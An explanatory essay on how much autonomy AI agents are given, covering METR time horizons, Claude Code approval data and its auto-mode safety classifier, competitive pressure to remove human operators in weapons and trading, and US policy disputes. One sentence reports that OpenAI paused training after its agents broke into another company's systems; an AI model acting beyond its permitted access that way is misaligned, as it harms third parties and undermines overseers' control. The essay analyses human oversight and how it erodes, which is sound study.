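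OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also says that, by its own measurements, it has already reached an earlier target, an automated "research intern" that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave target dates for both systems on a livestream in autumn 2025, The Information reported. He later described his vision to MIT Technology Review as "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that work indefinitely (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*).

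OpenAI says the automated researcher will work under human supervision. It says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. In another statement, OpenAI predicts that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". So the company wants systems that need less and less help to carry out research, but it does not say it wants them to choose the goals of that research.

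The intern still needs a lot of help. Over six months of this year, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. But by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which is too many for people to watch closely while doing their own jobs. Anthropic's researchers seem to be in a similar position. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they told the testing organization METR that their work advances mainly with help from AI and not through fully autonomous contributions.

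### How METR computes a time horizon

OpenAI described its intern by how long the same work would take a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, popularized this measure with what it calls the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most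 of the tasks, and the researchers defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For 21 tasks without human attempts, they estimated the length themselves.

They then had each AI agent try each task about eight times, and software scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

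Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the numbers that make the curve fit best. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is h · 4^(−1/β), which is a fifth of h if β is 0.86. This roughly matches Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, so at a fifth of that, its 80% horizon would be about 22 minutes.

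The curve also matters for deciding whether to attempt long tasks. If an agent's chance of success halved with every added length of its 50% horizon, it would complete a task six times as long as that horizon only 1.6% of the time. With β at 0.86, the fitted curve gives about 18%. Five or six attempts won't necessarily produce a success, though, because repeated attempts at the same task often end the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

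The measurements are more useful for tracking the trend than for judging any one model. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues calculated that horizons had doubled every 207 days up to early 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the paper's main authors says he has no idea whether the true figure is three and a half hours or six and a half.

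### Why a long horizon isn't a long time alone

The hours in a time horizon are the hours a person would need for the task. The first misreading listed in the same note is that they measure how long an AI can work independently. An agent that succeeds at a task is usually several times faster than a person, so one with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in less than one hour, perhaps with a programmer watching throughout. Conversely, a simple agent that sorts incoming mail unsupervised for a month has a lot of autonomy, though no single message would take a person more than a few seconds. METR would not count a thousand such messages as one long task, because a thousand workers could each sort one.

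METR's tests also can't show how an agent's need for supervision changes, because no person takes part in them. According to the January note, a three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project with no feedback. METR's data can't settle which of these is right.

The measure is still relevant to autonomy because it counts only what agents do unaided. It gives a rough idea of how much work people could hand over if they were willing to accept failure half the time. Often they aren't willing to. Some tasks need a success rate above 98% before they are worth automating, according to the note, and METR's suite is far too small to measure horizons at that level.

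Even the handover figure applies only to a particular kind of work. METR's human testers, like new hires, knew little about the projects they were given. On some real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers, and the AI agents' results matched what one would expect from the contractors' times. For tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

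Developers nonetheless treat success on long tasks as a sign of progress. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it mainly on difficult, long-horizon tasks to judge whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's summary before publishing it in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. OpenAI sorts its own researchers' requests by how long each would take a human and tracks success in each group. Many developers have also committed to using capability measures to decide what safeguards a model needs, as Kwa and colleagues point out, so a long horizon can be a reason for caution as well as a selling point.

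A developer could raise its models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete unaided) without wanting anyone to supervise them less. Better reasoning and fewer mistakes lengthen the horizon even if every product still asks permission at every step. But a developer that judges its progress by this or any other unaided benchmark has a reason to train models that don't need to ask. Judging progress this way is stronger evidence that a developer intends to build autonomy than capability alone, but weaker evidence than a declared aim.

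It is also becoming harder to tell how far such scores carry over to ordinary work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the capabilities they care about are getting harder to measure. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap is growing. His figures and METR's aren't strictly comparable, because real requests are vaguer than test tasks and OpenAI relied on an AI classifier to decide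 which ones had succeeded. But if Naam is even roughly right, anyone who uses METR's chart to judge how long an agent can safely be left alone will be much too optimistic.

### One request and five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues use a hypothetical agent to show how much autonomy can vary while capability stays the same. The agent has a fixed model and can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. The developer changes only the role it gives the user.

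As an *operator*, the user does the planning and most of the work. She opens a browser and the agent suggests search terms. She reads a report and asks for a summary. When she starts writing code to plot data, the agent offers to complete her lines. It may make suggestions unprompted, but it doesn't carry them out until she agrees.

As a *collaborator*, she shares the work. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She might have the agent read the reports while she analyzes the data. If the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells her, and she decides whether the article matters. She can take over any part of its work at any time.

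When she is a *consultant*, the agent plans and carries out the research, and asks her which parts of the literature deserve a closer look and whether its references seem reliable. She can pause it, comment and ask for changes, but she can't edit its work directly.

As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it needs something it can't get or decide on its own, such as a password or her consent to an action she listed beforehand. It shows her the plan but doesn't ask for feedback. If it can't open an article, it asks for a login if one would help and otherwise continues without the article.

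As an *observer*, the user makes the request and receives a finished report. The agent works around every obstacle itself. She can read its activity log, but her only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

The model would get the same benchmark score in all five cases, while the user's part shrinks from most of a day's work to a single sentence. Feng and colleagues devised the example as an illustration and didn't test it, so it doesn't show which version would produce the best report. They suspect the best version varies. An agent whose user only observes can compound a small early mistake over many steps, but a user who steps in on very complicated material might introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

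The roles are also less distinct in practice. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money only if its user approves a step. If the user always approves, the risks are much the same as if the agent needed no approval. They worry that approvers will lose interest and approve everything, and they list how to prevent this as an open question.

ExxonMobil, rather than the developer of the underlying model, decided how much autonomy to give two AI systems that Zheng and colleagues describe. One helps engineers with oil and gas wells, where staff have to review about 20,000 free-text field reports a year. It could carry out tasks by itself, but ExxonMobil allows it only to advise, because its conclusions are hard to check against any independent record and a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. The other, a data agent with restricted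 permissions, may act under supervision because its output is easy to verify and its repairs are reversible.

### How people use Claude Code

Inspecting an agent's code, as Cihon, Stein and colleagues propose, can show whether it has an approval step, but not whether anyone reads the prompt before clicking "yes". That requires looking at how people use the product, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 study. The study covered Claude Code sessions, which the company could follow from beginning to end, and a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models, which it could examine only one at a time. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and Anthropic's staff did not read the underlying conversations.

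In Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of a "turn", from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February, or because people came back from the holidays with more tightly defined work.

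Anthropic points out that the time people left Claude working rose steadily, even though new models came out during those months. If capability alone determined that time, it should have jumped at each release and stayed flat in between, so something else must have been changing between releases. Users may have come to trust the product or tried more ambitious projects, and Anthropic was also improving the software around the model every day. Anthropic thinks existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

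This is a good argument that capability wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't show that capability mattered little. People don't all switch to a new model immediately, and they may need weeks to discover what it can do, so a sudden improvement in the model could look like a gradual change in use. Turn length is also an awkward measure of capability, because a better model may finish the same job in a shorter turn, which would hide some of the improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't separate these effects.

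Data from Anthropic's staff are just as hard to interpret. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because they trusted Claude more, or because it went wrong less often.

Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude take all its actions without their approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users shifting from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

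It describes the increase in automatic approval as trust building up steadily. That may be right, but people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually keen, and some of them probably approved everything from the start. Users who disliked handing over control may have stopped long before then. Measuring how much individuals change would require following the same people over time.

Claude's own stops also affected how long it worked alone. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason, accounting for 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This fits Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous but, as Anthropic acknowledges, doesn't show that Claude asks at the right moments.

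METR's five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is the time a human would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts, with no one to ask. The longest turns, at about 45 minutes, were timed by how long Claude itself ran, with a user able to stop it. A task that METR counts as five hours long could therefore fit into a 45-minute turn.

### From asking permission to automated checks

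While Anthropic was collecting these data, Claude Code asked its user to approve each action unless the user had changed the settings. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default. The change took effect a week later for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones) checks each action in place of the user. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval.

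Users who had set their own default kept it, and large organizations at first had to choose auto mode themselves, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. On 22 October the company said it would extend auto mode the following week to new sessions in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans.

Anthropic gives safety as one reason for pursuing autonomy. Users approved 97% of the prompts they saw, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many were clicking out of habit. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented, so people do exercise judgment when the question seems worth it. Anthropic also paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early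 in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

The other reasons are commercial. Auto mode lets Claude work longer without stopping, which Anthropic says makes it more practical to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours on a large task. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

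All these figures come from Anthropic, which profits if people accept them. A 97% approval rate is what one would expect if nearly all the prompts were for harmless commands, and Anthropic concedes that most of them probably were. The testers worked in a mock environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. The 25% figure compares people who use auto mode with people who don't, and busy programmers may be more likely to turn it on. Pull requests also range from one-word corrections to a month's work, so 25% more of them isn't necessarily 25% more output.

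Whatever its effect on safety, auto mode gives the agent more autonomy if the user used to approve each action, because a classifier now reviews actions instead of a person. If the user had turned off permission checks, nobody was approving actions before either, so the agent keeps the same autonomy in this sense, but auto mode restricts what it can do. Among the roles Feng and colleagues describe, a user in auto mode is close to an approver, who hears from the agent mainly when it gets stuck. She can still interrupt and redirect the agent, so she is more than an observer.

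### Whether developers or users wanted it

The evidence that users want autonomy is strong. Before the new default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some of these commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some customers had gone further, such as Nuro, which runs research agents overnight so that their finished work is ready for review by morning.

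In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Approving dozens or hundreds of actions a day takes a lot of attention. But the same users reject many plans, and they interrupt the tool more as they gain experience. They seem to want the tool to interrupt them less and still give them a say in the larger decisions, so they want it to have a good deal of autonomy but not as much as possible.

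However, Anthropic did more than follow its users. In its earlier data, about 80% of newer users' sessions did not run on full automatic approval. Some of those users may have wanted it but not known about the setting, and habits may have changed by August. But the behaviour of experienced users doesn't show that beginners wanted to start in auto mode, and beginners are the most likely to keep the default. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the classifier uses. It presumably gave up that revenue because it wanted people in auto mode, though it may have wanted this partly because it thought the mode was safer than what they were doing.

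The model also came before the new default. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as built for long-running work, so it was already making models to run for long periods when most of its users' settings still required approval at every step. Customers no doubt influenced the decision to build such models, but their choice of settings could not have made the model able to work for hours. The developer decides how much autonomy is available and sets the default, and users then choose how much of it to use.

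This evidence doesn't show that Anthropic or its customers value autonomy for its own sake. If people approved actions instantly and carefully, Anthropic's stated reasons for removing approvals would largely disappear. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI likewise wants an automated researcher for the research it would produce, and says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't adequately safeguard. When it said this, it had just paused some training because its agents had broken into another company's systems.

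Demand for autonomy also depends on how easily people can check the result. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise from a distance, because a programmer can test the code before releasing it. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in its February sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so customers there may not want the same things as the programmers who approve everything in advance. ExxonMobil's well engineers have an agent that could do more, but the company still allows it only to give advice.

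## Why competition leads armed forces and firms to remove the human operator

An air force has an opponent that will exploit any delay, including the time it takes to ask a person. ExxonMobil has no such opponent when it works on an oil well, so it can keep its well engineers' agent as an adviser. If an air force removed the person, it would have an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated.

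In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) gives three military reasons for building autonomous weapons: communication links are limited and vulnerable, combat is getting too fast for people, and operators are expensive and get bored. Sparrow nevertheless supports a ban. The three military reasons differ in how much of the operator's job they would justify removing.

### Links, reaction times and bored pilots

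Pilots on the ground fly American Predator and Reaper drones over satellite and radio links that carry very large amounts of data. Sparrow points out that this limits how many drones a force can fly in one theatre, and excludes countries that have no satellites and no ally to lend them bandwidth. In a war between major powers, military satellites would probably be among the first targets. A remotely operated submarine could hardly fight, because submarines have to stay out of contact before and during combat to avoid detection.

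According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2024), Russian forces in Ukraine have consistently jammed GPS and drone control links, and have become better at degrading the Starlink satellite service.

A drone that loses its communications link doesn't have to choose its own targets. *Who's to Blame (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016) explains that a Predator flies in circles or returns to base, and *Disruption Anticipated* (Chatham House, 2018) reports that the larger Global Hawk can land itself. The commander loses the mission but keeps the aircraft. Commanders need a drone that can find the target by itself only if they want the attack to go ahead despite jamming.

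The best-known example is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made helicopter drone filled with explosives, which Libyan government forces used near Tripoli in March 2020. A UN report quoted in The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) described these drones as programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The magazine calls this the first known case of robots sent out to track and kill people, but the UN's wording describes the drones' programming and doesn't establish that any of them selected and killed someone while out of contact. Heller (2023) is similarly unsure about two other attack drones, the Lancet and the Punisher, because a human normally supervises both.

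Sparrow's argument from speed is mostly about air combat, where victory may depend on combining information from several sources within seconds. He thinks only machines may eventually be able to react in time to survive. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, already works this way. Normally an operator chooses what to shoot at. If too many threats arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, in which the computer selects the targets and fires. The operator can still stop it with an override switch.

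Sparrow calls the Phalanx automatic. He reserves "autonomous" for weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, it is somewhat uncertain what they will attack and why. Still, in automatic mode the Phalanx selects and engages targets without further intervention, and its operator may have only seconds to override it. The case for removing human approval is about as strong here as anywhere, because a captain who insists on approving each shot may lose the ship, and very little that approaches a warship at missile speed is harmless.

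Speed can also be a reason to remove the pilot from an aircraft while still leaving decisions to a person. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* describes a Chinese project for a supersonic fighter, the Anjian or "Dark Sword", that could turn sharply enough to kill anyone on board. That is a reason to have no one in the cockpit, but a person on the ground could still choose the targets if the link to the aircraft were fast and secure enough.

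Sparrow observes that operating a Predator or Reaper drone is extremely boring most of the time, and that fatigue and error cause a significant number of accidents. Operators also need training, salaries and medical care. Scherer adds that the US Air Force has had great difficulty recruiting and keeping drone pilots. The Chatham House chapter puts the cost of an hour's flying at $68,362 for the F-22, a crewed fighter, and $3,679 for the Predator. The difference doesn't show what an air force would save by removing the Predator's remote operator, because the aircraft are very different and both figures include a pilot.

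Most of the boredom comes from travelling and waiting, which a machine can do without choosing any targets. The Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship, sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back in January 2019. A navy can save a great deal of labour with ships like that and still have an officer decide when to fire. Automating that decision would save only a few minutes of the officer's time, which is little compared with the harm of sinking the wrong ship, so the financial argument is good for autonomous travel but rather weak for autonomous attack. The arguments from jamming and speed do apply to the choice of target.

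### The same pressure outside the armed forces

In 2015, the AI researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy generalized Sparrow's argument. They expected autonomous systems to become increasingly dominant in any broad domain with high stakes, adversarial decisions and a need to act quickly. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala later described a possible "race to the bottom of human control", in which states or companies keep reducing human involvement to gain an edge over one another. He compared it to governments cutting taxes or regulations to attract businesses.

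Gwern points out that a human approver limits how fast a process can go. In an ordinary office, a slow approval wastes some time, but in a contest the rival uses that time. The disadvantage of keeping a person in the process therefore depends on how fast the rival has become, and it can grow even if an armed force or firm changes nothing itself.

High-frequency trading meets all the conditions. Firms make money by beating one another to a trade by fractions of a second, and no person can approve a trade that quickly. A firm that required human approval would have to leave the business. The same speed makes errors expensive. In 2012, a glitch in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American firm, cost it $440 million in less than an hour.

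Sotala takes the case as a sign that some companies will hand control to machines despite such risks if the potential profit is large enough. One loss can't show whether automated trading is profitable on average, but firms continued to trade this way. He also expects large, established firms to be more cautious because they have more to lose. A start-up founder could put several AI systems in charge of companies, give each a little money, and risk only that initial stake. Creditors, customers or bystanders would bear most of any further damage.

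### A game with two players

Two sides can both remove their operators even when both would be better off keeping them, as a small example shows. Suppose A and B are rival armed forces, and each chooses once whether to keep its operators. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for each side.

| | B keeps operators | B removes operators |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps operators | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
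| A removes operators | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its operators, A gets 3 points by keeping its own and 4 by removing them. If B removes its operators, A gets 1 point by keeping its own and 2 by removing them. A therefore gains a point by removing its operators whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both remove their operators and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them.

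This is a prisoner's dilemma. As in Carlsmith's market for flammable tables, there are strong incentives to produce something that nobody prefers. Each side removes its operators on purpose, but would gladly sign an agreement to keep them if it could be sure the other side would comply.

Accidents can reverse the result. Suppose that a side that removes its operators bears the full loss from the accidents that follow, and that this loss averages c. If the rival keeps its operators, a side gets 4 − c by removing its own and 3 by keeping them. If the rival removes its operators, those payoffs are 2 − c and 1. Keeping operators is therefore better in both cases once c is greater than 1, so both sides keep them and get 3 each without a treaty.

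Because c is an average, a rare accident has this effect only if its damage is enormous. An accident with a 1% probability must take away more than 100 points, which is 25 times the best outcome in the table. Decision-makers must also believe in the risk before the accident happens.

Who bears the harm matters just as much. Suppose that each time one side removes its operators, the risk of accidental war lowers both sides' payoffs by 0.9. If B keeps its operators, A still gains slightly by removing its own, getting 3.1 instead of 3. If B has removed them, A gets 0.1 by keeping its own and 0.2 by removing them. So both sides remove their operators and end up with 0.2 each instead of 3, even though the risk from each removal does 1.8 points of damage across the two sides. Knight Capital bore at least most of its loss itself, but a state whose weapon kills foreign civilians bears only part of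 the harm.

The example assumes that the faster force gains an advantage. If a force without operators made so many mistakes that its payoff was only 2.5 against a rival that kept them, neither side would want to remove its operators first. Each would do so only if it expected the other to, and credible reassurance could be enough to prevent that. Rivals that face this choice repeatedly may also hold back for fear of retaliation. But each side has to be able to see whether the other has removed its operators, which is difficult if a single software setting may be all that determines whether a drone needs an operator's approval.

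### What American policy allows

The Pentagon has made the competitive argument in its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, which it revised without announcement in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the new text envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon writes that the speed of future warfare and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

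A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This statement needn't contradict the doctrine, since the official described present practice and the passage on complete autonomy is about the future.

The main policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, already defined autonomous weapons in the sense used here. The 2023 definition, as Heller notes, explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon can count as autonomous even with a person on the loop. The 2012 version, as quoted by Scherer, defined a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets or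 groups of targets that an operator has selected.

American policy requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless it qualifies for an exemption, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website. This review is in addition to the testing and legal checks that other weapons go through. The policy makes removing the operator slower and harder to do carelessly, but the directive behind it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", an official told the trade site Breaking Defense.

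That may be changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. One aim, which the Office of Senator Gallego quotes, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later to ask how the department would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgment. The directive's current safeguards include geographical limits on use, a means of stopping the weapon and resistance to enemy tampering, according to the excerpt of his letter in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

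The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revision since. Commentators disagree about what to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions, because people use several incompatible ones. The CSIS analysis favours treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

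The CSIS proposal addresses a real gap. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to generate lists of suspected targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) rightly warns against equating these systems with autonomous weapons, because they support decisions and don't carry out attacks. It also warns that operators may come to approve such recommendations automatically. Anthropic suspects that many Claude Code users approved its permission prompts in the same way.

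### Money and reorganization

The Pentagon's reorganization shows the American commitment to autonomy more clearly than any one spending figure, because the individual services keep most of the money for buying these systems. On 30 September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. An office for unmanned systems will recommend how to divide investment among the services and test a faster way of buying equipment, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

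The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth proposed doesn't exist yet, and the budget powers he wants for it may require legislation. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own budget line. Two months after Hegseth's proposal, the project's leaders issued a memo with near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

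The Army gave the clearest account of what it wants to buy. Its acting secretary ordered it to field four kinds of autonomous system sooner, by fiscal year 2028: "fires" (artillery, rockets and missiles), combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and resupply boats. A resupply boat needs to navigate without a crew, but it doesn't need authority to use lethal force. We can therefore infer from the word "autonomous" in a military programme that somebody wants fewer people involved, but often little about whether the machine will choose targets.

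Other countries are investing too. The Scientific American article lists Russian work on automating the T-14 tank, a combat module from the Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov that can choose and attack targets, and Chinese work on AI-powered tanks and warships. Manufacturers like to advertise, so their demonstrations are only modest evidence of what an army will use.

### Where the Geneva talks stand

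Sparrow thinks a global treaty may be the only way to prevent these weapons, given the competition between states. In the example, a treaty could add a penalty for removing operators that applies to both sides at once. Diplomats have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers.

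The talks made some progress in 2026. On 4 September, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus. The report contains what Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls "elements for an instrument". Campaigners wanted states to use these elements to negotiate a binding protocol within a year.

After a week of talks in Geneva that ended early on 21 November, member states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group can recommend making it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, though the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee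 of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block a decision. States that expect to gain most from removing operators can therefore block the penalty that would discourage them. Some observers want to prepare for negotiations outside the convention, where no state would have a veto. But a treaty without the main producers would leave its members with the payoff of 1, because they would keep human operators while the producers remained free to remove them.

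Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol on limiting autonomous weapons or would have accepted one (LB.ua, *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН*, 2026). It is also fighting a war in which jamming gives it a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack without an operator. A country can build such weapons because its enemy might, and still prefer that neither side had them.

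### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon helps to show who wants autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September 2025 it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court petition, summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

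The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), refused to give up these two in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February. He called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected to using them now, saying that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them and that proper oversight and guardrails don't yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted.

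The department said it would contract only with AI companies that accepted any lawful use. According to Amodei, it threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. In March, Hegseth applied the label under two laws. He argued in court that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations.

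The courts have split so far. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reported.

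Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, the court had not announced a decision, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. None of these rulings settles whether fully autonomous weapons are a good idea.

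The demand also doesn't prove that the department wanted to put Claude in one. A customer may reject restrictions simply because it doesn't want a supplier deciding what it can do. Amodei said that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had never held up the military's use of Claude, which suggests that the argument was over future uses. Together with the revised targeting doctrine, the demand is decent evidence that the Pentagon wants the option of complete autonomy, but weaker evidence that anyone there has decided to use it.

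Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence about Anthropic because it was expensive. The company knew about the threats when it refused, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It may have underestimated that cost, or expected the stand to help its reputation with staff and other customers. Still, a company that wanted autonomy everywhere would have signed. A few months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The two decisions are compatible if Anthropic wants autonomy where people can check the results and undo mistakes. By Amodei's account, that policy could allow fully autonomous weapons if they were more reliable and had proper guardrails.

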